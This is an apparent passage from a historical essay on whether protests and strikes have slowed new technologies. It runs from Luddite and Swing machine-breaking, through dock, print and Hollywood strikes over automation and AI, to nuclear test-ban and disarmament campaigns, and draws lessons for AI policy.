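Farmers in many districts did not return to general use of threshing machines until the early 1840s, which Griffin calls arguably Swing's greatest success. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper by Voth and Caprettini, used newspaper advertisements from 1832 to 1853 to measure the delay. It estimated that a parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery than a parish where riots had happened. The journal version omits this estimate. The gap may partly reflect low wages in the riot districts, which would have given farmers less reason to buy machines.

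The threshing machine was also easy to give up. Some Wiltshire farmers put theirs out in the open for the crowd to break. So many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, rebuked them. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued that farmers gained little from the machines because the men they displaced still had to be supported, which parishes paid for through a local tax. Small farmers had another reason to oppose the machines, which were expensive and so favoured their larger rivals. In the East Anglian riots of 1822, one farmer bribed labourers to break a machine.

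Cloth manufacturers had more to gain from machinery. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire went on strike, burned mills and hayricks, and frightened most local manufacturers out of using shearing frames for several years. Ten years later in Yorkshire, croppers around Leeds took only a fortnight to destroy most of the frames in all but the largest mills, or to scare owners into disabling them. But the largest mills kept their frames, and the rest soon followed. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites contemporary figures that put the number of machine-worked shears in Yorkshire at about 100 in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817, when about a third of the shearmen were out of work.

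Over the following decades the West of England lost much of its cloth trade to Yorkshire. This is roughly what Dafoe's mechanism predicts for a place that refuses a profitable machine, although Yorkshire had other advantages, including cheap coal. The delays lasted from a few years to about a decade, and I know of no English district where machine breaking kept a profitable machine out permanently.

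Hobsbawm suggests that workers often acted too late because employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and anyone displaced could find other work. By the time a slump came, the machines had their own operators, and hand workers could put little pressure on employers by withholding their labour. The shearmen resisted for longer because they were few, skilled and organised, and still controlled much of the supply of labour. Both points support the expectation that workers do better while their employer needs them.

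### Bargains nobody had to keep

Riots did win concessions. Hobsbawm credits them with a sizeable wage rise for Northumberland miners in the 1740s. But nothing obliged employers to keep their promises. The machine-breakers could only threaten to come back, whereas legal unions would later be able to strike openly and put what they won into a contract. Nottingham hosiers agreed to raise rates in 1811, but some ignored the agreement, which set off more frame-breaking. In December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates because their parish had gone back on its deal.

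The government did not need the votes of the Luddites or the Swing rioters, so it risked little by hanging them. When they did have influence, it usually came through people with more standing, such as sympathetic magistrates, small employers who also disliked the machines, or frightened voters. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though many small employers must have known who had broken their frames.

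An illustrator or call-centre worker whose employer is bringing in AI is in much the same position as a cropper in 1812, but has the right to vote and to join a union. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are in a different position from the croppers, who were defending their livelihoods against a harm already visible in their wages and had a skill that employers still needed. Most people who fear a catastrophe have no such skill to withhold, and they are asking others to act on a future danger that many experts dispute.

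Unlike the croppers, campaigners who warn of an AI catastrophe can also hope to win by persuasion, because a catastrophe would harm the developers too. A developer who came to believe the warnings would have reason to stop, at least if rivals did the same. A shearing frame that worked perfectly enriched the mill owner and ruined the cropper, so no argument about the machine could have reconciled them.

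## Strikes over automation, from the docks to Hollywood

Unlike the Luddites, twentieth-century unions could strike openly, and many did so or threatened to when employers brought in machines. Some won pay and job guarantees that lasted for decades, while others lost every job they were defending. The outcome depended in large part on how long the employer could operate without the union's members.

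### What gives a strike its force

An employer facing a strike can compare the cost of giving in with the cost of holding out, which is its daily loss multiplied by the number of days the union's strike fund and members' savings will last.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike costs a company $10 million a day, the strikers can last 30 days, and their demands would cost the company $200 million. Holding out could cost $300 million, so the company does better to settle. If machines can cover 60% of the output without the strikers, the strike costs $4 million a day, or $120 million over 30 days, and the company does better to wait. Waiting costs less than settling once machines cover more than a third of the output. At 60%, the strikers still have some influence, because the company might pay up to $120 million to avoid a stoppage, but they can no longer get everything they asked for.

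Managers, replacement staff and stockpiles can reduce a strike's effect too. The daily loss also changes as a strike goes on. A newspaper that fails to print loses that day's sales for good, while a factory can often catch up afterwards. On the docks, most of the loss falls on importers and shops waiting for goods, and they tend to press the government to step in.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why the hand workers Hobsbawm described so often acted too late.

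### The West Coast docks

In the 1950s, gangs of dockers on the US West Coast still moved most cargo by hand. Union rules limited the weight of each sling load, set the size of the gangs, and often made men handle the same goods twice. Harry Bridges, who led their union, the ILWU, concluded that it could hold off new methods for some years but not for good, so he proposed selling the rules while employers would still pay for them.

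The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. The union dropped its restrictions on sling loads, gang sizes and repeated handling so that employers could change their methods and use labour-saving devices (ILWU Local 19, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)*, 1960). Safety rules stayed in force. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for the dockers. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension. Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of the new methods, and the fund guaranteed those men a minimum income if work ran short.

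Work did not run short, partly because of cargo for the Vietnam War, and in 1966 the union shared out the money it had set aside for the guarantee. The economist Paul Hartman found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that the employers saved far more than they had paid into the fund. The deal left out men without full registration, who had no guarantee when work was scarce.

The shipping container then cut the work much further, and in July 1971 the dockers struck. They stayed out for about 130 days in all, with a court-ordered break, and in 1972 won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for the next grade. By the late 1990s the employers were complaining of slowdowns and wanted the union to return to the original intent of the 1960 bargain, according to *Longshore settlement may bring 3 years of labor peace*. In 2002, after employers had locked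 the dockers out for ten days, the two sides made another such trade. The employers won the right to modernise and agreed to raise the yearly pension for 35 years' service from $39,900 to $63,000, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*.

Full-time registered dockers, clerks and foremen earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025). The association represents employers, so it has a motive to advertise how well they pay, and its figure leaves out casual workers. Even so, the dockers who kept their jobs have clearly shared in the gains, but they did not keep the machines out. In a letter to the Port of Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) traced the arrival of containers to the 1960 agreement and noted that later contracts also allowed automation.

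### Wapping

Britain's newspaper printers refused the kind of bargain Bridges made, and for several years this worked. By the 1970s computers could let journalists type their articles straight into the page, which would have removed the need for the skilled men who retyped them in metal. The owners of *The Times* stopped publishing in December 1978 to force the change through. After nearly a year and losses of about £40 million, they resumed publishing without the change. They had nowhere else to print the paper, so the printers' cover rate was zero, in the terms of the invented example.

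Rupert Murdoch, whose company News International bought *The Times* in 1981, removed that obstacle. The company fitted out a plant at Wapping in east London, and members of the electricians' union learned to run it. The company told the print unions that the plant was for a new evening paper. It then demanded that the printers accept a ban on strikes and let managers change working methods however they wished. About 5,500 printers struck on 24 January 1986, and the company dismissed them all without redundancy pay. Most of the journalists moved to Wapping for an extra £2,000 a year. A road haulage firm delivered the papers, because railway workers might have refused to.

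News International's four national titles kept appearing throughout the strike. Pickets gathered outside the plant for more than a year, and police made over 1,000 arrests. A court seized the funds of the largest print union, SOGAT, for organising a boycott of the papers' distribution that a recent law had made illegal. The unions gave up in February 1987. The dismissed printers received about £60 million, roughly £11,000 each, but did not get their jobs back. Other national newspapers soon adopted the same technology and employed far fewer printers.

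Murdoch needed more than computers to defeat the printers, since the same machines had been on the market in 1978. He also needed a second plant, a rival union willing to staff it, journalists willing to cross the picket line, and the new law. But the printers had waited until the company could do without them, and by then they had very little bargaining power. They had, though, kept well-paid jobs for about seven years after *The Times* first tried to change them.

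### The East Coast docks

Dockers on the US East and Gulf Coasts belong to a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association. About 45,000 of them went on strike over pay and automation on 1 October 2024. Almost nobody else could unload a container ship in their place. Analysts at JPMorgan had estimated that a strike could cost the US economy up to $5 billion a day, far more than the port employers stood to lose. President Biden, five weeks before an election, declined to ask a court for the 80-day pause that federal law allows and pressed the employers to improve their pay offer. The employers raised the proposed increase from nearly 50% to about 62% over six years, and the dockers went back to work after three days.

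That deal settled pay and left automation for later talks. In January 2025 the two sides agreed on a contract that runs until September 2030, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may bring in semi-automated cranes but must hire an additional docker for each.

The ban on full automation goes further than anything the West Coast dockers asked for in 1960. But the previous contract already included it, so the strike only preserved it. The employers may also have given up less than it seems. A 2018 McKinsey survey found that automated ports had lower running costs than conventional ones but also lower productivity. The ban also has no effect at other ports. Rotterdam opened an automated terminal in 1993, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have them too.

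### Hollywood in 2023

When the writers' union, the WGA, opened talks with the studios in 2023, it asked for limits on AI, and the studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers struck on 2 May. No AI system of the time could write a script that a studio would film unchanged, so AI did almost nothing to help the studios withstand the strike, but their stock of finished films and series did help. That summer, Warner Bros. Discovery reported saving over $100 million in cash, largely because it was not paying for production. By September it expected the strikes to cut its earnings for the year by $300 million to $500 million. The writers settled later that month, after 148 days.

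Under the 2023 contract, text from an AI system does not count as literary material or as source material. This protects writers' credit and pay, because a writer who adapts someone else's material usually gets less of both. A studio can still have an AI system draft a script, but it must pay the human who rewrites the draft the same amount as if no draft had existed. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it. The studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated text. The writers wanted a ban on training AI with their scripts but did not get one. The union only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

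Actors struck in July and stayed out for 118 days. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, said they won more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding, along with the union's first protections around AI. A studio now needs an actor's informed consent to make a digital replica of them, and has to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. The actors failed to block "synthetic" performers, AI-generated characters that resemble no particular person. Studios only have to notify the union and bargain before using one.

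### The 2026 renewals

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. Fortune (2026) reported that the writers reached a deal within weeks of starting talks, and members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456. The actors approved theirs by 91% on a turnout of about 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The WGA's contract summary sets out the writers' new AI terms, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the actors'.

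| | From 2023 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a replica that the actor already owns | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, a minimum daily rate and repeat fees |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with arbitration |
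| Replicas during a strike | No specific rule | Barred where the actor could have refused the work |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train AI | No duty to notify | Written notice and, if the union asks, a discussion that includes payment |

The test for synthetic performers could be strict or meaningless, because the two sides did not define "significant additional value". A studio has to show that the synthetic performer adds such value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to be paid. If the studio breaks the rules, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor would have earned, so the penalty is no longer limited to the wages the studio saved.

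Without the rule on strikes, a studio might finish a film with replicas of the actors on the picket line. The union has in effect bargained over how much of the work machines can cover during a strike. It is less certain that the rule would hold in practice, because unions usually strike after a contract has expired, and lawyers could argue over which of its terms survive. The rule also covers only replicas, so in 2030 a studio might turn to synthetic performers.

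The unions won weaker financial terms than in 2023. Actors' minimum pay rises by 3% a year, compared with successive rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% after the 2023 strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Writers accepted 1.5% in the first year and higher health premiums, although the companies agreed to put another $280 million into the writers' health fund. The studios were making fewer shows, which weakened the unions and probably made both sides reluctant to go through another strike. It is therefore hard to know how much the 2023 strikes contributed to these terms, but they gave the studios good reason to take the next strike threat seriously.

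### Schools, clinics, newsrooms and city halls

San Francisco's teachers struck in February 2026 for the first time since 1979, over health care, wages, special education staffing and AI. After about a week they reached a tentative agreement that AI would not replace their jobs. Brown (2026), in *SF Educators Win Protections Against AI, but Tech Expansion Continues*, reports that the district resisted the union's central AI demand, a ban on using productivity gains from AI to cut staff or increase workloads. The district kept bringing AI tools into schools, partly with money from the software company Salesforce.

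In March, therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large California health care provider, struck for one day in a dispute partly over AI. A clinic can rebook most of a day's appointments, so it loses little money in a strike this short, but managers can see how many staff would join a longer one.

Journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, walked out on 8 April after 28 months of talks on a first contract. They wanted a commitment that AI would not replace jobs and a say in how the newsroom used it. Management answered that it would not "make promises we can't responsibly keep" (Scott, *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*). The union accepted the principles of ProPublica's existing AI policy, which requires journalists to review any AI-assisted work and disclose it to readers. But it wanted those principles in the contract, so that management could not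 change them alone. CalMatters, another nonprofit newsroom, had already signed a contract in 2025 that bars AI from replacing any employee.

City workers in Oakland, California, won protection from AI layoffs without striking. On 22 October, 94.1% of voting members of their union, IFPTE Local 21, authorised a strike, according to the Greek business site Newmoney.gr. They wanted a guarantee that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI, as well as notice of new systems and a right to bargain over them. The union called a one-day strike of more than 1,000 workers for 5 November (Russell, 2026, *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5*). About a week before that date, the city agreed to a three-year deal that requires it to retrain or transfer workers whose jobs AI threatens instead of laying them off. The union then postponed the strike.

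The deal includes raises of 2.5%, 2.5% and 4%. Yassin (2026), in *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026*, gives no official figures for the city's opening offer but had heard from several sources that it contained no general raise and asked workers to pay more towards pensions and health care. Yassin also notes that the mayor's administration settled only after the strike votes. The dispute was mostly about money, so the 94.1% is a poor measure of how many would have struck over AI alone.

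Unlike a film studio, a city still collects taxes while its staff are on strike, and it saves their wages. But residents lose patience, and they vote. That may explain why the threat of a one-day strike was useful in Oakland, though it would hardly have troubled News International.

### Terms of use, a share of the gains, and the decision to build

Many people conclude from disputes like these that strikes win terms for how a technology is used and a share of its gains, but do not decide whether anyone builds it. For AI, the claim about terms has the most support. The NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Some of these provisions are enforceable. When Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without consulting the union, its journalists took the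 company to arbitration, and management removed the tools.

Workers who cannot strike have had less success. Ontario bars hospital staff from striking and sends their disputes to arbitrators. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that a union for 14,000 of these workers asked for advance notice of AI that hospitals expected to use, but the arbitrators refused, calling the duty too "onerous". Unions also have to enforce the terms they win. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* reports that Yale's clerical and technical unions say the university brought in a $150 million AI tool without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires.

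The evidence that strikers win a share of the gains from automation comes mainly from the docks. Disputes over AI have mostly produced promises about jobs and consent. San Francisco's teachers asked for a rule on productivity gains and met resistance, and Hollywood's unions got talks on training fees. The dockers of 1960 could bargain with work rules that prevented employers from cutting costs. Few office workers have such rules, and their employers often cannot yet say how much AI saves them. Legislatures seem unlikely to secure workers a share instead. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed speeches in 33 national parliaments and found that compensation made up 2.3% of the responses speakers raised to AI's effects on work, while investment and support for adoption made up 55.2%.

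No strike described here stopped a technology from being built, but unions have sometimes decided whether a particular employer or place would use it, as with the East Coast ban on automated terminals. In Columbus, Ohio, the transit workers' union won a contract in 2024 that lets it veto any plan by the transport authority to use driverless vehicles. Unions have achieved more through politics than through strikes. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that labour groups helped to block proposals favouring driverless vehicles, and that such bills stalled in at least eight states that year. Developers kept building the vehicles and ran them where the law allowed.

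The same limit applies more strongly to frontier AI, because a strike against an AI company's customer costs the developer some sales at most. Unions represent 11.2% of American workers and 4.4% of those in computer occupations, so even if every union contract banned AI, nearly nine in ten workers would be outside the ban.

Strikes by the people who build data centres, supply their electricity or make chips could delay AI development itself. But American building unions have generally welcomed data centres because the construction employs their members. Chip workers would struggle to stop production because machines largely run their factories. When Samsung's largest union struck over pay in July 2024, the company said that production continued without disruption.

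## Nuclear weapons: the test ban, the freeze, Sweden and Kazakhstan

The governments of nuclear-armed states have mostly believed that their survival depended on the bomb, and no protest movement has made the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France give up its arsenal. But protesters have helped to change where states tested the weapons, how leaders talked about them, and possibly whether Sweden built any.

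### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

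Scientists then found fallout in people who lived far from any test site. One of its ingredients, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk and into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 researchers and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth to measure it. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much in their teeth as children born in 1950.

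In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. On 1 November 1961 women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demand an end to testing. The organisers, who called themselves Women Strike for Peace, claimed that 50,000 took part.

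The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, in August 1963. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit to Women Strike for Peace, Pauling and the campaign group SANE. But Kennedy had wanted a ban before the women marched, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers, and both hoped to slow the spread of the bomb, especially to China. The campaigners probably did more to make a ban popular enough for the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, than to convince Kennedy of the need for one.

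The treaty did not ban underground tests. Kennedy promised the military chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its thousand or so tests after the treaty. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Atmospheric testing met all three conditions under which Pi and colleagues found that disputes over AI end quickly. The harm was clear, everyone knew who was causing it, and governments could easily test underground instead. Once the fallout stopped, most of the public lost interest, although the arsenals kept growing.

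### The Freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt that bound both sides, which in AI debates would be called a conditional pause.

The historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how quickly support for a freeze spread. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze resolution passed it. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the Freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate.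 It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72% in favour and 20% against.

None of these votes bound the president. The House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, and in the same month voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected the Freeze. The Democratic party put the Freeze in its 1984 platform, but President Reagan won a second term that year and never negotiated one.

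The campaign did worry the White House. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials saw it as a threat to funding for new weapons and perhaps to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and sent its members around the country to speak against the Freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents helped start it, but the FBI found no evidence that Moscow directed it.

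Reagan's tone changed as well. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a Freeze resolution, he began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, it might be time to propose to the Soviet leader that both sides eliminate all nuclear weapons.

### Who deserves the credit for the INF Treaty

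The agreement people most often connect with the protests is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The dispute began when the Soviet Union aimed new missiles at Western Europe and the United States planned to station its own there in reply. In early 1981, West European leaders facing large protests at home were already pressing Reagan to resume negotiations, according to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. That November, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, but Moscow refused. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983 despite huge demonstrations, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

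George Bush, Reagan's vice-president, said in 1992 that their administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that "peace through strength" had worked. The historian John Lewis Gaddis takes a similar line, according to Wittner. The 1987 treaty supports this view, since it closely resembled Reagan's 1981 offer and the Soviet Union accepted it only after the American missiles were in place. But the Soviet Union first responded to those missiles by leaving the talks, and it made no deal until it had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He and two senior Soviet officials denied that American military power had intimidated them, although politicians rarely admit to giving way under threat.

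Reagan's own convictions are another explanation. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had hated the weapons for decades and did not need protesters to prompt him to say so. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in policy to late 1983, when American officials learned that Soviet leaders had feared a real attack during a NATO exercise. Fischer's timing fits the softer policy of 1984 better than it fits Reagan's words of April 1982, which came 18 months before the exercise and a few weeks after the Freeze reached Congress.

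Wittner answers the sceptics partly by pointing to Gorbachev, whom he calls a "movement convert". Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and said in 1988 that the new Soviet thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, doctors and scientists. But Western audiences would also have liked hearing this, and Gorbachev had other reasons to disarm, above all that the Soviet economy could not sustain the cost of the arms race.

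The timing of the treaty counts against Wittner's account. If pressure from the streets had forced Reagan to sign, he should have done so in 1982 or 1983, at the height of the campaign, but by 1987 the movement had shrunk badly. NuclearBan.US, a group that campaigns for boycotts of nuclear weapons makers, points instead to boycott and divestment campaigns, but it goes too far in saying that American policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, because Reagan opened talks on long-range missiles in June 1982. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concluded in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push a reluctant American government to the negotiating table by making it electorally riskier to refuse and by strengthening supporters of arms control in Congress and the bureaucracy.

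Knopf's claim is narrower than Wittner's and easier to defend. The Freeze very likely changed how Reagan spoke and brought forward the talks on long-range missiles. European protesters may also have influenced what the governments negotiated about, as The Nation argues, although they failed to stop the deployment. The evidence that protest produced the treaty is much weaker. Wittner also writes that by the early 1990s the campaign had achieved its goals, including an end to the deployment of new weapons, but the United States began to deploy a new submarine missile, the Trident II, in 1990.

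### Sweden

The Swedish military began research on nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the late 1950s the country could build one. Sweden belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union. In 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly asked for the bomb, and in 1957 a poll found slightly more Swedes in favour than against.

The women's organisation of the governing Social Democratic party came out against the bomb in 1956. Writers and other campaigners formed an Action Group against a Swedish Atomic Bomb in 1958. Among the party's leaders, the foreign minister firmly opposed the bomb, while the prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first sympathetic to it. Erlander avoided a split in the party by putting off the decision. The government did not let scientists build a bomb, but it let them study how to defend the country against nuclear weapons, which also preserved some of the expertise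 needed to build one.

By the mid-1960s opponents far outnumbered supporters, and the case for the bomb had weakened for other reasons. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) lists a small arsenal's limited value as a deterrent, the risk that it would draw Sweden into a war, and the cost to the welfare state. The air force and navy also came to fear that the bomb would use up the money for their aircraft and ships. The United States refused to help Sweden build a bomb but supplied fuel for civilian reactors on condition that Sweden did not use it for weapons. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

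Harrison did not study the case in detail and rates the protesters' influence as low. Protest probably mattered most around 1958 to 1960, when the government feared for its unity and postponed the decision. The delay gave the other objections time to accumulate, and the government eventually decided against nuclear weapons.

Sweden turned down nuclear weapons, and for more than fifty years it neither suffered for this nor changed its mind. Dafoe's mechanism, in which rivals punish a society that refuses a powerful technology, would lead us to expect one or the other. Sweden's record is good evidence that a rich, exposed country can turn down a decisive weapon. But Sweden could refuse partly because a friendly power, the United States, had nuclear weapons. Swedish planners privately counted on American help in a war, and in 2024 Sweden joined NATO, whose members rely on American nuclear weapons.

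### Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union tested most of its nuclear weapons at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 1958 the local governor wrote secretly to the Soviet leader about radiation's effects on people there, received a little aid for the region, and soon lost the job. Togzhan Kassenova, who wrote a history of Kazakhstan's nuclear weapons, told Putz (2022) that real opposition became possible only in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev was loosening political control.

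On 12 and 17 February 1989, radioactive gas escaped from underground tests, and Geiger counters in a nearby military settlement detected it. On 26 February the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, a candidate for the new Soviet parliament, went on television and called a public meeting. The campaigners named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with protesters at the American test site, and collected more than a million signatures within weeks.

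That December, Soviet officials admitted that the movement had led them to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Three of the 18 had taken place before the movement existed, so officials cancelled 11 of the remaining 15.

Threats to coal production seem to have helped the movement against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan. The movement's own chronology, *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990), held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, reports that miners in the Karaganda coalfield threatened in October 1989 to strike unless testing stopped. Miners had shut down much of the Soviet coal industry that summer, so the government had reason to believe them. The Global Nonviolent Action Database dates such a threat to the summer of 1990, but the chronology dates from May 1990,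 so it must describe an earlier one. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was on 19 October 1989.

Early in 1990 the Soviet government offered to close the site by 1993 after 27 more tests, and the campaigners refused. They also opposed moving the tests to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, and formed a joint committee with people there. The Soviet Union still carried out a test there in October 1990, which was its last. Kazakhstan's government closed Semipalatinsk on its own authority on 29 August 1991, after a failed coup against Gorbachev had thrown Moscow into turmoil, as Kassenova recounts.

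The movement had unusual advantages. Suleimenov was a prominent insider, Kazakhstan's leader Nursultan Nazarbayev quietly sympathised, and Gorbachev had already halted Soviet tests for a year and a half between 1985 and 1987 in the hope that the Americans would follow. Even without the protests, testing might well have ended in 1991 as the Soviet state fell apart. The cancellation of tests in 1989 is harder to explain without the protests, since the government had scheduled those tests and could have carried them out.

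Protest had much less to do with Kazakhstan's decision to give up the weapons themselves. The new country inherited 104 intercontinental missiles with more than 1,400 warheads, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of Kassenova's *Atomic Steppe*. It never had command of them, and in 1992 Nazarbayev, fearing Russia, suggested keeping them for a time. Kassenova attributes the decision to give them up to the new state's need for foreign investment, markets and membership of international institutions, and to American diplomacy. The last warheads left for Russia in 1995.

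Kazakhstan has kept its independence and attracted investment. Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Like Kazakhstan, Ukraine did not command its inherited weapons, so it is uncertain whether they would have protected it. Even so, fewer governments are now likely to see giving up the bomb as safe.

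### How each side could check the other

States that fear each other will limit a weapon only if each can catch the other cheating. The 1963 treaty met this condition without requiring either side to let inspectors in, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust that aircraft and instruments can collect outside the tester's borders.

The negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but from a distance a small one could look like an earthquake. The United States asked for about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union, which suspected spying, offered three. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who visited seven sites at random would have a 7% chance of finding the test each year, and a 52% chance of finding at least one over ten years.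 With three visits a year, the ten-year chance would be 26%. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten a year, three visits would give a 97% chance over ten years. In this example, better seismometers improve detection more than the four extra visits the governments were arguing about.

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American scientists to set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. A 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons had been stuck in the US Senate amid accusations of Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 the US and Soviet governments each let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

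The INF Treaty was easier to verify than a numerical limit because it banned all the missiles it covered, so finding even one would prove a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to Kieninger, under inspections that went beyond what earlier negotiators had thought possible. Each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years.

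The Freeze would have been harder to verify because it covered production, and warheads can be built out of sight indoors. Barnett's proposal to monitor large AI training runs has a similar gap, because satellites can detect a large data centre but not researchers improving their methods on far fewer chips.

### What was left in 2026

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. SIPRI expects the total to start rising, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly and states are deploying new ones faster. China has around 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country.

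The agreements between the superpowers have lapsed. In 2017 Russia began deploying a missile that broke the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either arsenal. Inspections had already stopped, first because of the pandemic in 2020 and then because of the war in Ukraine, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). President Trump did not take up a Russian offer to keep the limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

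The halt to testing has lasted longer, though it is under strain. A 1996 treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, but it has never come into force because the United States and several other countries whose approval it needs have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered officials to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, could not establish whether that meant nuclear explosions or only missile flights, and later statements from the administration did not settle the question. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it still observed its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026).

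The ban on atmospheric tests has fared best, since no country is known to have carried one out after 1980. The nuclear powers gave up little because they could still test underground, and any violation would be detected within days. The limits on missiles and warheads required them to give up more and to keep cooperating, and those limits ended when relations between Washington and Moscow broke down.

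On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed Reagan's 1982 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no talks on reducing the weapons.

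## Nuclear power in Germany, Austria, France and the United States

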